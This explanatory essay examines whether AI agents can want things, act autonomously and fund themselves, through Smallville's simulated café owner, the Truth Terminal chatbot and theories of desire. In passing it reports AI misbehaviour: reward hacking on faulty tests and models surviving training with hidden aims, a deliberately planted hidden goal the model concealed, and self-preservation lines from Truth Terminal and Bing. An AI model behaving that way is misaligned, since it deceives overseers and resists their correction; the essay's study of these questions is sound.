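# Whether AI systems can want things, act on their own and earn money

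## What it means for an AI system to want something and to earn money

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text, and usually trained further to follow instructions. An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with tools, a memory and an objective, so it can send emails and edit files as well as answer questions. Companies and hobbyists have begun using agents to try to earn money in areas such as trading and freelance work. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes systems whose users need only state an intent such as "make money" and leave the detailed steps to the agent.

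People often confuse two questions about such a system. The first is whether it wants anything, in a sense that helps explain what it does. The second is whether it could find work, do it and collect payment without anyone directing it, and make a profit after paying for its own computing. Either can be true without the other, since a vending machine can make a profit without wanting anything, and many people who want to run a profitable restaurant go broke.

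### How an agent does a small job

Suppose someone tells an agent to earn money by translating restaurant menus. It has to find a customer, translate the menu and send a bill. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software, and much the same loop would work for the menu job.

The scaffold, which is the ordinary software around the model, first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request. The model processes this text and outputs either a message for the user or a request for a tool, such as a web search for restaurants in Lisbon whose menus exist only in Portuguese. The scaffold, not the model, runs the search, adds the results to the end of the prompt and sends it all back to the model. The model's next output can then be a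 request to email the first restaurant on the list. The scaffold and model repeat this loop to translate the menu, save the file and send the bill.

In Codex, the loop stops when the model produces a message for the user instead of a tool request, and control returns to the user. An agent running a business has to resume work later, because the restaurant may take two days to reply. Something has to restart the loop, such as a timer, a program that feeds in new mail, or a person who types "carry on". Accounts of autonomous agents tend to leave out what restarts the loop, though it makes a considerable difference to how autonomous the agent is.

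An agent's memory of a customer consists of the text that the scaffold gives the model. Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle in one call. When the record of a Codex session grows too long, the software replaces it with a shorter version. An agent that agreed to a price of $20 on Monday can bill that amount on Friday only if the shorter version includes the price or the scaffold stored it somewhere the agent will look.

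### Goals, dispositions and rewards

People use the word "goal" for several parts of this arrangement. An assigned goal is an outcome that a person states in the agent's instructions, in this case earning money from menus. It is text, and anyone who can edit the prompt can replace it.

A trained disposition, such as eagerness to help, sits in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and is present whatever the prompt asks for. If the restaurant's owner writes back that business is slow, an agent assigned the goal of making a profit may well do the menu for free, because its training favoured obliging answers. The depth of such dispositions is disputed. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), follow the philosopher Raphaël Millière in calling them shallow, because they shift with the wording of a prompt and don't come from deliberation about right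 conduct. Early training on text, later fine-tuning, the standing instructions and the user's request all shape behaviour at once, with no clear ranking among them.

In reinforcement learning, a reward is a score that a program gives the model's behaviour during training. The program then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The restaurant's $20 is not a reward in this sense, because it changes no weights unless a developer later trains the model on the record of the sale.

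A model trained with reward does not necessarily aim at reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training selects what drives an AI system, describes a coding agent whose reward is the number of test cases passed plus a score from a reward model, a second network that grades the output. If some of the tests are faulty, an agent that aims only to pass the correct ones will miss out on reward, because passing the faulty tests and getting a high score from the reward model also increase its reward. Training then pushes the agent towards something slightly different from what the developers intended. The essay shows that quite different motivations could lead to the same top score in a simplified version of this set-up. An agent might pursue reward for its own sake, pursue some distant end and treat a high score as the way to survive training with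 its influence intact, or have a patchwork of habits that happen to fit the training tasks. Current models also often fall short of the top score, partly because they never found the tricks that would have achieved it. So a developer who knows what the training rewarded still has to observe the agent to learn what it pursues.

### Four senses of "want"

In the behaviourist sense, a system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever goes on inside it. For example, if the payment page is down when the menu agent tries to bill, it might email an invoice instead, and when the email bounces, look up the restaurant's phone number and send a text message. Persistence through varied obstacles comes in degrees, and it is much better evidence of wanting than one success without obstacles, which is only weak evidence. The wanting belongs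 more to the whole loop than to the model, because the model would do nothing further about the bill if the scaffold did not keep putting it back in the prompt. Some writers on AI risk argue that skill at long tasks brings this kind of wanting.

In the interpretive sense, a system wants something if describing it that way helps predict what it will do. The classic example is the chess-playing computer in Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971). A human opponent cannot follow the program's calculations, and tracing the electrical currents would be hopeless. But the opponent can predict its moves by supposing that it has the goal of checkmate and certain information about the board, and then working out the most rational move. Dennett added that none of this means the computer really has desires. Later philosophers have gone further. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) takes from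 Goldstein and Lederman a definition on which a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough.

An agent that repeatedly fails to get something can still want it in the interpretive sense, but not in the behaviourist sense. If the menu agent keeps sending its bill to the wrong address, it does not bring about payment, but we can still predict what it will do next by assuming that it wants to be paid and believes the address is correct. This kind of prediction fails when behaviour is too erratic. Goldstein and Levinstein think this may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires, since a small change in the wording of a question can produce a very different response. They consider two replies. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent with its own desires,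 or perhaps a single steady aim, such as pleasing the user, explains the varied responses. They leave the matter open. The first reply seems to suit an agent that plays a single game of chess better than one that runs a shop for months over hundreds of separate sessions.

A functional want is an inner state that represents an outcome and drives action towards it. To find one, researchers have to examine the model's internal workings. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports an experiment on its model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". A representation of "rabbit" was active before the second line began, although the researchers had expected the model to improvise until the last word and then look for a rhyme. When they suppressed that representation, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they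 inserted the concept "green", the line ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The inner state therefore helped determine what the model wrote.

A rhyme at the end of one line is a very small thing to want, and Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation even on short prompts. In a case closer to the everyday meaning of "want", described in the same article, researchers trained a variant of Claude to pursue a hidden goal of catering to the biases of reward models. The variant tended not to reveal this goal when asked, but they found traces of it inside the network. The case shows why a model's own account of what it wants is poor evidence either way, but not that such goals arise by themselves, because the researchers put this one there deliberately.

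Philosophers disagree about whether an inner state of this kind counts as wanting something. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that a wide range of theories allow agents built on language models to have desires, though theories that require a human-like inner organisation may not. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that these systems have the kinds of agency that people attribute to them. It argues that a model's inner states might track things in the world without the model doing anything intentionally. Goldstein and Levinstein expect the functional question to be easier to settle than the interpretive one, because researchers can inspect every number inside a language model but cannot do the same with a brain.

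Felt wanting, such as a thirsty person's desire at the sight of water, involves consciousness. Whether an AI system can act on its own does not depend on it. Dennett's method helps a person play against a chess computer whatever that person believes about the machine's inner life. Qu and colleagues assume that language models are not self-conscious and go on following instructions, yet they still regard agents that fund themselves as a near-term possibility. The restaurant gets its menu and its bill whether or not the agent feels anything. Felt wanting might matter a great deal, however, to whether switching the agent off could wrong it.

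### Three degrees of independence

Like "want", "autonomous" can mean several things. It can mean that an agent chooses the means to a goal, as the menu agent does when it picks Lisbon over Madrid or email over the telephone. It can also mean that the agent chooses its own goal, or that it earns enough to keep running without a sponsor's money.

AI agents already commonly choose the means to a goal. Goldstein and Levinstein point to coding agents that take a large objective from a user, break it into parts, write and test the code, and revise the plan when it fails. It is much harder to tell whether an agent has chosen the goal itself, because any long job creates instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help with something else. Money is usually one of these. An agent that opens an email account to find customers has chosen a means. If it kept collecting email accounts after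 the menu business had closed, there would be some reason to suspect a goal that nobody assigned.

An AI system can earn its own keep without choosing its own goal. Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as, roughly, a system that acquires the resources to sustain its own operation and needs no continuing human participation. Yet the agents they analyse keep to a top-level objective that a developer specified, such as long-term survival or steady revenue, and do not rewrite it. An agent could also pursue a goal of its own while running on the servers of a company that pays for the electricity.

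### When an agent breaks even

For the money there is an exact test. Qu and colleagues call an agent self-funding when its expected revenue at least equals its operating cost over the same period, be it a day or a week:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq M + T + S + F + W$$

On the left is the revenue, *R*, that the agent can expect on average. The costs on the right are these:

- *M* is the cost of inference, which means running the model each time the loop calls it.
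- *T* is the cost of outside tools and paid services, such as a search service that charges by the query.
- *S* is the cloud bill: the rent of the server on which the scaffold runs, with its storage.
- *F* is transaction fees. Qu and colleagues have cryptocurrency payments in mind, but a card company's commission would play the same part.
- *W* is the waste from failures and retries: the model calls and services that went into work the agent had to do again.

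In a made-up example, an agent sells three menus in a week at $20 each, bringing in $60. It spends $25 on inference, $5 on tools, $12 on its server, $3 on fees and $10 on failed attempts, a total of $55, which leaves $5. If the price of model calls rose by a quarter, the same work would make a loss. Long exchanges with a fussy customer also reduce the margin, because the loop sends the growing record back to the model at every step, although software can reuse earlier computation to limit the cost, as Bolin explains.

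The condition is about averages, so an agent that satisfies it can still run out of cash in a bad week unless it holds a reserve. It has no separate term for stock, so it suits agents that sell digital work better than agents that run a shop. It also has no term for human labour, so if a friend of the developer spends an hour each evening calming customers for free, the result is the same as if nobody had helped. Qu and colleagues complain that the field lacks thorough benchmarks that measure revenue and operating cost together, which is a reason for caution when a report gives only an agent's revenue.

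### Five questions to put to each case

The cases range from a character in a simulated town to agents with real bank accounts, and they can be compared by asking the same five questions about each.

1. Where did the goal come from? A person may have written it into the prompt, training may have built it in, or the agent may have picked it up on the way to something else.
2. Did the goal survive obstacles? Refusals, broken tools and long delays are more informative here than a smooth run.
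3. What did the goal give way to? An agent might drop its price for a pleading customer, or simply lose the thread when the record grows too long, and these are different kinds of failure.
4. What did people supply? The list can include starting money, accounts in a human's name, physical labour, and a rescue when things went wrong.
5. Did income cover costs? The costs have to include the computing that a sponsor paid for, over the same period as the income.

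## Whether a simulated café owner wanted to hold a party

Isabella Rodriguez runs Hobbs Cafe in Smallville, a computer-simulated town. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) filled the town with 25 characters in the style of the game The Sims. They gave Isabella the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party at the café from 5 to 7 p.m. on 14 February, but didn't script any of the invitations. Philosophers have since used her as a test case for whether an AI agent can want something, partly because anyone can read her goal, memories and plans, which are all in plain English.

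### How the town worked

One language model, gpt3.5-turbo, now several generations old, produced the words and actions of all 25 characters. Each character started with a paragraph about their job and acquaintances, which the scaffold split into phrases and stored as memories. The scaffold then logged what the character saw and did in a "memory stream" of sentences such as "Isabella Rodriguez is setting out the pastries".

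The log soon grew too long for the model's context window, so the scaffold gave each record a score and put only the top scorers into the prompt:

$$\text{score} = \text{recency} + \text{importance} + \text{relevance}$$

Recency falls by half a percent for every simulated hour since the scaffold last retrieved the record, or about 11% in a day. The language model rates importance from 1 to 10. It gave 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking a crush on a date. Relevance measures how close the record's meaning is to the current situation. The scaffold rescales all three scores to a range of 0 to 1, then adds them.

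Two or three times a day, the scaffold also prompted the model to draw general conclusions from recent records and stored them as "reflections". For each new day, the model wrote a plan in five to eight chunks, then broke the chunks into hours and the hours into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. During the day, the scaffold repeatedly prompted the model to decide whether the character should continue with the plan or react to something new. When a user set Isabella's stove to "burning", she turned it off and made her breakfast again.

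Park and colleagues add in a footnote that such verbs are shorthand and that their characters, like animated Disney figures, "do not imply genuine agency".

### Who came

Isabella invited friends and customers as she met them and spent the afternoon of the 13th decorating the café. She asked Maria, a regular, to help. The researchers had also given Maria a crush on Klaus, and she invited him to the party.

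At the end of the two days, Park and colleagues asked every character whether they knew about the party. Thirteen did, including Isabella, who was the only one who knew at the start. The researchers traced each "yes" to a conversation in that character's memory to check that no one had made up the answer. Of the twelve guests who had heard, five came. Three others said they had other commitments. Rajiv, a painter, for example, was too busy with an upcoming show. The remaining four had expressed interest but made no plan to go on the day.

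The goal of holding a party came from a person. It lasted despite many chances for characters to forget something, though nobody tried to stop the party. Isabella otherwise rarely said no to other characters, even when they proposed a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event, neither of which suited her. She later said that she was very interested in literature. Park and colleagues suspect that training the model to follow instructions made the characters too cooperative. People also created the café, the town and the characters. The simulation earned no real money and cost thousands of dollars in model calls.

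This was a single simulation of two days. *Infected Smallville* (2025), a later study of how the threat of disease affects social life in the same town, gives a little more evidence. In one of its runs without the threat, Isabella's plan was again to set up at three o'clock and host from five to seven.

### What the main theories of desire imply

Philosophers disagree about what a desire is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory ties desire to action. In its usual version, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. The simplest version leaves out belief and counts any disposition to act so as to bring something about as a desire for it, which would mean that a woman who tends to stutter desires to stutter.

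Isabella fits this dispositional theory well. She had records of who her friends and customers were, and if those records were true, inviting them was a sensible way to get a party. But a disposition also covers situations that never came up, such as whether she would have moved the party to the pub if the café had flooded. She coped with the stove, and when a user made her shower leak, she fetched tools and tried to fix it, which suggests she might have adapted. Park and colleagues report no such interference with the party itself.

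In Jerry Fodor's version of the representational theory, beliefs and desires are inner states that have content, cause behaviour, and largely obey the generalisations of everyday psychology, such as that people do what they think will get them what they want. Isabella's memory seems to fit this theory well, since it contains sentences that cause her behaviour.

The scaffold kept the sentence about the party in the same log as entries about pastries. A record that Isabella wants to plan a party might be only a belief about herself, and people can be wrong about what they want. A man may sincerely believe that he wants to learn the piano and never touch one. If Isabella's sentence is a desire, that is because the model planned her days around it and did not merely repeat it when someone asked. Deleting the sentence and running the simulation again would test this, but Park and colleagues report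 no such run.

For interpretationists such as Dennett and Donald Davidson, to desire something is to want it in the interpretive sense. Unless one takes Isabella to want the party, her two days are a string of unrelated chats followed by unexplained decorating. Dennett also requires that talk of beliefs and desires explain a system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. To predict that Isabella will ask for help with the decorations on the 13th, one has to think about what a party needs. It is not enough to know that the scaffold put a sentence about a party into the prompt and the model continued the text accordingly.

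The same method works badly on some of the guests. Four characters expressed interest in going to the party, so an interpreter would expect them at the café, but they stayed away. Perhaps the invitation did not score highly enough to be included in the prompt the scaffold used to generate the day's plan. Another resident, Tom, remembered that he had to discuss the mayoral election with Isabella at the party, but was not sure whether there was a party. Faults like these are easier to explain by how the software works than by what the characters wanted.

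Reward-based theory implies, by contrast, that Isabella did not want the party. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder holds that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning, which the brain's dopamine system carries out in humans. On his view, action and pleasure are normal effects of a desire, not part of what it is. Nothing in Smallville rewarded Isabella for progress towards the party, and the simulation did not change the model's weights. She learned in a sense, since her memory grew and her reflections affected later plans, but no reward drove that learning.

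The theory has the awkward consequence that a creature that could neither move nor feel could still desire sunny days, provided it learned in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as the least plausible theory of desire before one considers the neuroscience. The theory's defenders reply that desire is a natural kind, so science has to discover what it is, and that it may lack the features people most associate with it.

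### Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument

In *AI Wellbeing*, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that such agents have desires, using Isabella as their example. They go through the theories of desire one at a time without trying to settle which is right. They concede that theories requiring a human-like inner organisation are an exception, and that a theory defining desire as a disposition to feel pleasure would exclude an agent with no conscious experience.

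An argument of this form does not depend on any single theory being right. But the theories are not independent. Dispositionalists and interpretationists look at much the same behaviour, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also overstate how thoroughly the agent pursued the party. They write that it met every resident of Smallville to invite them, but Park and colleagues found that about half the town had heard about the party. The argument survives this correction, because a host who invites half the town may want a party just as much as one who invites everyone.

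Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also face a problem about fictional characters. A novelist can give her heroine a full set of beliefs and desires, and work out at each step what the heroine would do. If Isabella wants a party, then the heroine would seem to want things too. They reply by comparing the heroine to a marionette, whose every movement, however lifelike, is explained by the puppeteer's thoughts about that movement. They suggest that a system has beliefs and desires of its own only if its behaviour can be explained without other minds' thoughts about that behaviour.

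The researchers don't stop Isabella from passing this test, because none of them was thinking about Maria and the decorations. The language model is a harder case. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) argues that the text given to a model constrains the beliefs, desires and intentions of a hypothetical author, and that the model continues the text to match. This is rather like what the novelist does. If the model thinks about what Isabella would do next, she is its marionette and any wants are not hers. She passes if it has no thoughts at all, so the argument for Isabella works best if the model has no mind. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can probably accept that, since they doubt that a bare language model has desires stable enough to make it an agent.

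### Butlin's account of agency

The philosopher Patrick Butlin, in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), asks instead how a system came to behave as it does. He begins with Fred Dretske's view that a system acts when it has learned to produce some behaviour because an inner state tracks something in the world, as when a bird learns to peck at red pellets. AlexNet, a program that sorts pictures into a thousand categories, learned to label pandas in the same way, but it pursues no goal. Each of its answers is right or wrong on its own, and none affects which picture comes next.

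What is missing, on Butlin's account, is sensitivity to instrumental value. An agent has to have learned its behaviour through a process that takes account of how its outputs change what it meets next, and that works to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode. Reinforcement learning does this. In a common version, Q-learning, the program keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action it adjusts the estimate in the direction of this difference:

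$$R + \gamma\,Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

Here *R* is the reward just received, *s′* is the new situation, *a′* is the best action available there, and γ is a number that discounts later rewards.

A hypothetical robot café owner receives a reward of 10 for a full room and nothing for sending invitations, with γ at 0.9. After several parties, it has learned that opening the doors to invited guests is worth 10. The next time it sends invitations, the difference is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so the program raises the value of inviting people. The robot comes to send invitations because they lead to a full room, even though sending them brings no immediate reward.

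Isabella never learned in this way to throw parties. Her scaffold makes plans, but Butlin holds that planning without learning is not enough for agency. Training a model to predict text is not enough either, because the model's guesses during training don't affect the text that comes next.

Many chatbots have had a further round of reinforcement learning, in which people rate whole replies. Butlin mentions this kind of training but does not say whether it produces an agent. It arguably meets his condition to some extent, since each word the model produces becomes part of its input for the next word, and the rating depends on the whole sequence. If so, the training gives the model the goal of producing replies that people rate highly, not of holding a party. This would be consistent with the café owner's inability to refuse a Shakespeare reading at her party. Newer systems trained with rewards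 on long tasks have a better claim to be agents in Butlin's sense. That claim still holds after training stops, because their outputs still result from the kind of learning he requires.

The most awkward case for the account is a mimic. Suppose engineers record everything the robot café owner does and train a second robot to copy it by showing it the correct action for each situation. The two robots behave alike, but on this account only the original is an agent. Butlin accepts this, and also that a perfect replica of a human being that formed by chance in a swamp would not be an agent straight away. The distinction doesn't help predict what the robots will do, but it does help explain why their behaviour exists at all.

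Other philosophers use different criteria for agency. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines it by a system's current ability to model what would result from different actions, regardless of the system's past. Isabella's scaffold prompted for one plan at a time and never for a comparison of several, so it is unclear whether she would qualify. Butlin also gives weight to looking ahead. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), he argues that reinforcement learners have a minimal kind of agency, and that those which search forward through a model of their environment can reasonably be said to act for reasons.

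Isabella could lack a goal in Butlin's sense and still have a desire in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's. Butlin says his account of goals does not describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, so the two views conflict less directly than they may seem to.

### Someone wrote the want into a prompt

Many people's first reaction is that Isabella did not want anything, because the researchers typed in her wish to hold a party. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly call the apparent desires of AI agents in general "parasitic on explicit instructions".

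But where a desire came from does not usually decide whether it is one. People get desires from advertisements, parents and friends, and presumably from their genes. Isabella's case looks different mainly because the origin is so easy to see. The party also does not seem to have served a deeper want. When asked what she was passionate about, Isabella mentioned making people feel welcome and planning events. In a person, that might suggest what Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly, among others, have discussed as a "realizer" desire, a desire for something as an instance of what the person wants more deeply. But the party was in Isabella's memory from the beginning, and the model may well have inferred the passion from it.

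The objection is stronger if it is about how easily the want could be replaced. A user of Smallville can speak to a character as its "inner voice". When a user did this to tell John, the town's pharmacist, that he was going to run for mayor, John decided to run and told his wife and son. A person whose ambitions changed whenever somebody whispered to them would hardly seem to have ambitions. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) found a related weakness in newer models. In one experiment, the models' answers were generally not consistent when the researchers varied the conditions, although the answers showed some more specific consistency and did not vary only at random.

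Isabella's desire to hold a party was supplied to her and was probably fragile, but it still organised two days of behaviour. A model that plays a character does not necessarily share the character's wants. This problem becomes more serious when a chatbot asks for money in its own name.

### The model does not understand the words

If "party" means nothing to the model, perhaps the sentence in Isabella's memory cannot be a desire for a party. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, which language models cannot plausibly have. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues instead that a model's outputs can have meaning and be true or false, even though its use of names is not connected to human chains of communication.

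Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument gives less support than it seems to for denying that Isabella wanted to hold a party, because it starts from the claim that models lack the right intentions. Whether a system like Isabella has intentions is very close to the question of whether it wants anything, so an opponent needs an independent reason to deny that it has them.

Evidence from inside language models somewhat weakens the objection. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a small model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. A separate program could read the state of each square from the model's inner activity with an error rate of only 1.7%. The model also played well from an opening that the researchers had left out of its training, so it had evidently not just memorised sequences of moves. Tracking the squares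 on a board falls far short of understanding Valentine's Day, but the result shows that training on text alone can produce inner states that represent things other than text.

Characters in Smallville connected the word "party" to a place and a time well enough for five guests to arrive at five o'clock. But their understanding was patchy. Some walked into shops that had closed for the day, and others walked in on someone in the college dorm's one-person bathroom, apparently because dorm bathrooms usually have room for several people.

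### Nothing matters to her

Isabella would not have minded if the party had failed. In *Infected Smallville*, her status on the day of the party described her as "feeling excited and motivated", but a language model wrote that description, and nothing in the town's software makes it true.

If desire is a disposition to feel pleasure, the simulated café owner could want to hold a party only if the system were conscious. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that most theories of desire don't require such a disposition. They think a person could be moved by duty alone, without pleasure, and that we could know that visiting aliens had desires before knowing whether they were conscious.

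Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also discuss the philosopher Chris Heathwood's distinction between being disposed to get something and being genuinely attracted to it. A man with a compulsion to switch on every radio he sees is disposed to do so without being attracted to it. They suggest that an agent might count as attracted to an action when it reaches the action by reasoning from its basic goals, rather than by habit or in some abnormal way. Isabella could meet that standard, but so could a good route planner. Readers who think attraction has to involve some feeling will say that this standard describes something other than attraction.

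Veit, in a 2026 reply, *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, argues that sentience should remain a requirement for welfare and that dropping it has stranger consequences than keeping it. *AI Wellbeing: Measuring and Improving the Functional Pleasure and Pain of AIs*, a different paper from Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's similarly titled one, reports that current models behave robustly as though some things are good for them and others bad, and that they try to end the bad ones when they can. It does not claim that the models are conscious. Butlin, writing about experiences that feel good or bad in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, asks what an inner state would need in order to represent something as good or bad.

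### A thermostat would qualify too

A thermostat has an inner state that tracks the temperature, and it turns on the heating when the room is cold. If Isabella wants a party, it seems the thermostat must want the room to be warm.

Theorists block this conclusion in different ways. Dretske and Butlin exclude the thermostat because it has learned nothing. Dennett's condition excludes it because its wiring explains its behavior at least as well as talk of its desires does. One can also accept the conclusion, or something near it. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) point out in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that interpretationism is compatible with very simple creatures having beliefs and desires, and does not presuppose that they are conscious or intelligent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini put simple sensors at one end of a spectrum and adult humans at the other, with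 language agents closer to the humans than self-driving cars are.

Wanting, in the behaviourist sense, seems to be a matter of degree. A thermostat has only one way to warm a room, so if someone unplugs the heater, it keeps sending the same signal. Isabella had several ways to pursue her goal, including talking to people, decorating and recruiting a friend, and she could revise a plan when something went wrong. That puts her well above the thermostat, but how far above depends on how she would have handled obstacles, which nobody tested.

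### Disputes about the word and about the system

Suppose two philosophers have read Isabella's whole memory stream and all the code, and agree about every line. If one follows Schroeder and the other follows the dispositional theory, they still disagree about whether she desired the party. Running the simulation again would not settle this, because they disagree about what "desire" means or ought to mean. The same is true of most of the argument about thermostats, and of the question of whether a perfect mimic has goals. It is partly true of the dispute about meaningless outputs, which depends on what a word needs to have a meaning.

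Other disagreements are about how the system works. Would Isabella still hold the party if her best customers begged her to cancel it, or if the café closed? Does the model have an internal state that represents the party, and would suppressing that state stop the preparations? Would she act the same way over the two days if the instruction were reworded? Whether the system feels anything is also a question of fact, but there is no agreed test for it. The other questions can be tested by experiment, and researchers have begun to measure goal pursuit in more recent agents. The simplest experiment on Isabella is to delete the sentence about the party and see whether she still decorates the café, which anyone can do because the code for Smallville is public.

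## Truth Terminal, a chatbot that asked for money and received it

In July 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in Bitcoin to fund Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted crude jokes and prophecies on the social network X. That October a stranger created a cryptocurrency in its honour, the bot promoted it, and some people began calling the bot the first AI millionaire. Unlike Isabella's party, which stayed inside a game, Truth Terminal's posts reached people with money to spend. The success of those posts does not settle whether the bot wanted anything.

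### How Andy Ayrey made it

Andy Ayrey is an artist and web designer who lives in rural New Zealand. *Slop World*, Dodge's account based on interviews with Ayrey, traces the Truth Terminal project to early 2024, when he set up two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus to talk to each other endlessly and put the conversations on a website. In one of about 9,000 conversations, the copies made up a religion about "goatse", an obscene image from the early web.

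Ayrey then tried to train a copy of himself to keep Claude company. A mistake in his code filled the training text with moments when something he said had made Claude refuse, and the copy behaved like an attention-seeking teenage troll. It was a version of Llama 70b, an openly available model, and about 500 megabytes of text were enough to change its character, according to CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, an interview with him. Its fixation on goatse therefore looks like a result of its training, and partly an accident.

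Ayrey told CIP that when he first switched the model on, it produced lines about not wanting to be deleted and feeling sad that he turned it off after playing with it. He gave it an account on X so that it could make its case in public. Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* dates the account to 17 June 2024.

The model posted by typing commands into an imitation computer terminal. *Truth Terminal*, an hour-by-hour reconstruction, reproduces some of the text that the terminal fed to it. This text included a warning that the model sometimes got stuck on one train of thought, an instruction always to return to Twitter, and a description of the posting command as its best friend. So the bot kept posting at least partly because it was instructed to.

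Ayrey also influenced what the public saw. He told CIP that he selects among "branches", the alternative continuations the model generates, and steers towards the more novel ones. International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* reports that he has said the posts are the bot's own, but that he filters them first "to check for isms and infohazards".

### The grant

Before Truth Terminal asked Andreessen for money, Ayrey had posted a picture of the bot's answer about what it would do with $5 million. Andreessen noticed, posted "FREE Truth Terminal" on 8 July, and told the bot he was interested in giving it money to see what it would do.

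The bot replied with a list that included a new processor, more "AI tunings" and "financial security", along with plans for a film and a token that only people who had interacted with it enough could buy. It added that it was willing to make money as long as it could continue to "make fart jokes, write poetry and think about the goatse singularity". Andreessen accepted the terms and asked for a Bitcoin address.

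Ayrey controlled the wallet. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* argues that Andreessen knew he was donating to Ayrey, who could change the bot's code or shut it down at any time. a16z, the venture firm Andreessen co-founded, seems to take a similar view, since its *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation* names Ayrey among the firm's grant recipients. Blockworks guesses that Ayrey nudged the bot towards Andreessen, but offers no direct evidence.

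### The coin

For the next three months, the bot did very little about money, with only a single post about plans for a token, according to the reconstruction in *Truth Terminal*. On the evening of 10 October, it posted about an imaginary species called Goatseus Maximus and said it would keep writing about it "until I manifest it into existence".

About an hour later, someone on X linked the bot to a new coin with almost the same name, GOAT for short. An anonymous user had created it on pump.fun, a website where anyone can launch a memecoin, a cryptocurrency based on a joke whose price depends largely on hype. The Information reports that the bot then promoted the coin without prompting from Ayrey. But according to the reconstruction, Ayrey asked the bot at 1:16 a.m. whether it endorsed the coin, and twelve minutes later the bot said it did.

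Within ten days, traders had pushed GOAT's market capitalisation, the price of one coin multiplied by the number of coins, past $500 million, and it later reached $1.3 billion. Blockworks estimated that Ayrey and Truth Terminal together held only about 0.3% of the coins, all of them gifts, worth about $1.35 million when GOAT was valued at $450 million. According to Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?*, the bot's own wallet held more than $500,000 when GOAT was worth just under $300 million. IQ.wiki put the wallet at more than $832,000 once GOAT had passed $400 million.

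Other people then made thousands of coins in the bot's honour and sent it some, hoping that a mention would raise the price. CryptoRank reported that by about the beginning of 2025 the bot had more than 500 kinds of token, worth $43 million on paper. Most of them had risen sharply in the preceding weeks, so the figure is a poor guide to their value now. It was doubtful even then, because selling a large holding of a small coin would practically destroy the coin's value. According to Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future*, Ayrey sold the bot's holdings of Fartcoin, one of the biggest of these coins, in a private deal on condition that the buyer held them responsibly.

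Ayrey had promised in a post to transfer the wallet to a trust or something similar, and to leave the holdings alone until there was a transparent way to decide what to do with them. In January 2025 he set up a foundation that lets the bot enter into contracts with the help of human custodians. He also had to deal with a hacker who used his account to swindle people, and he built a filter to reduce the bot's exposure to crypto promoters. From the first post to the foundation, a person did everything that required more than writing text.

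### The role-play view

One explanation of the bot's pleas is that it was playing a character. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare a chatbot to an actor in improvised theatre. The prompt describes a character, and the model continues the conversation as that character plausibly would. Its training text gives it many characters to draw on, including humans who fear death and fictional machines that resist being switched off. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over his. On the role-play view, this statement reflected no plan to survive, because the underlying model has no goals of its own.

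Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot that has agreed to think of an object has not normally picked one. It only gives answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits just as well. Its character is unsettled in the same way, since many characters are consistent with what it has output so far, and each new reply rules some out.

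Someone could test Truth Terminal the same way, by generating its answer to the $5 million question a hundred times and counting how often the same requests appear. If one answer includes a film and the next a yacht, the published answer is weak evidence of what the bot would pursue. Ayrey has presumably seen some of this variation, because he chooses between branches, but the bot's followers see only what he picks. A person who always picked the funniest of ten continuations could give an account a steadier personality than the model's.

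Shanahan and colleagues applied the role-play view mainly to base models, which have had no further training after learning to continue text. They allowed that the distinction between a model and its characters might start to break down after reinforcement learning. Ayrey did train his model further, though with ordinary training on text, as far as his accounts show. The effect was somewhat similar. The training put the troll into the weights, so the character did not depend entirely on a prompt.

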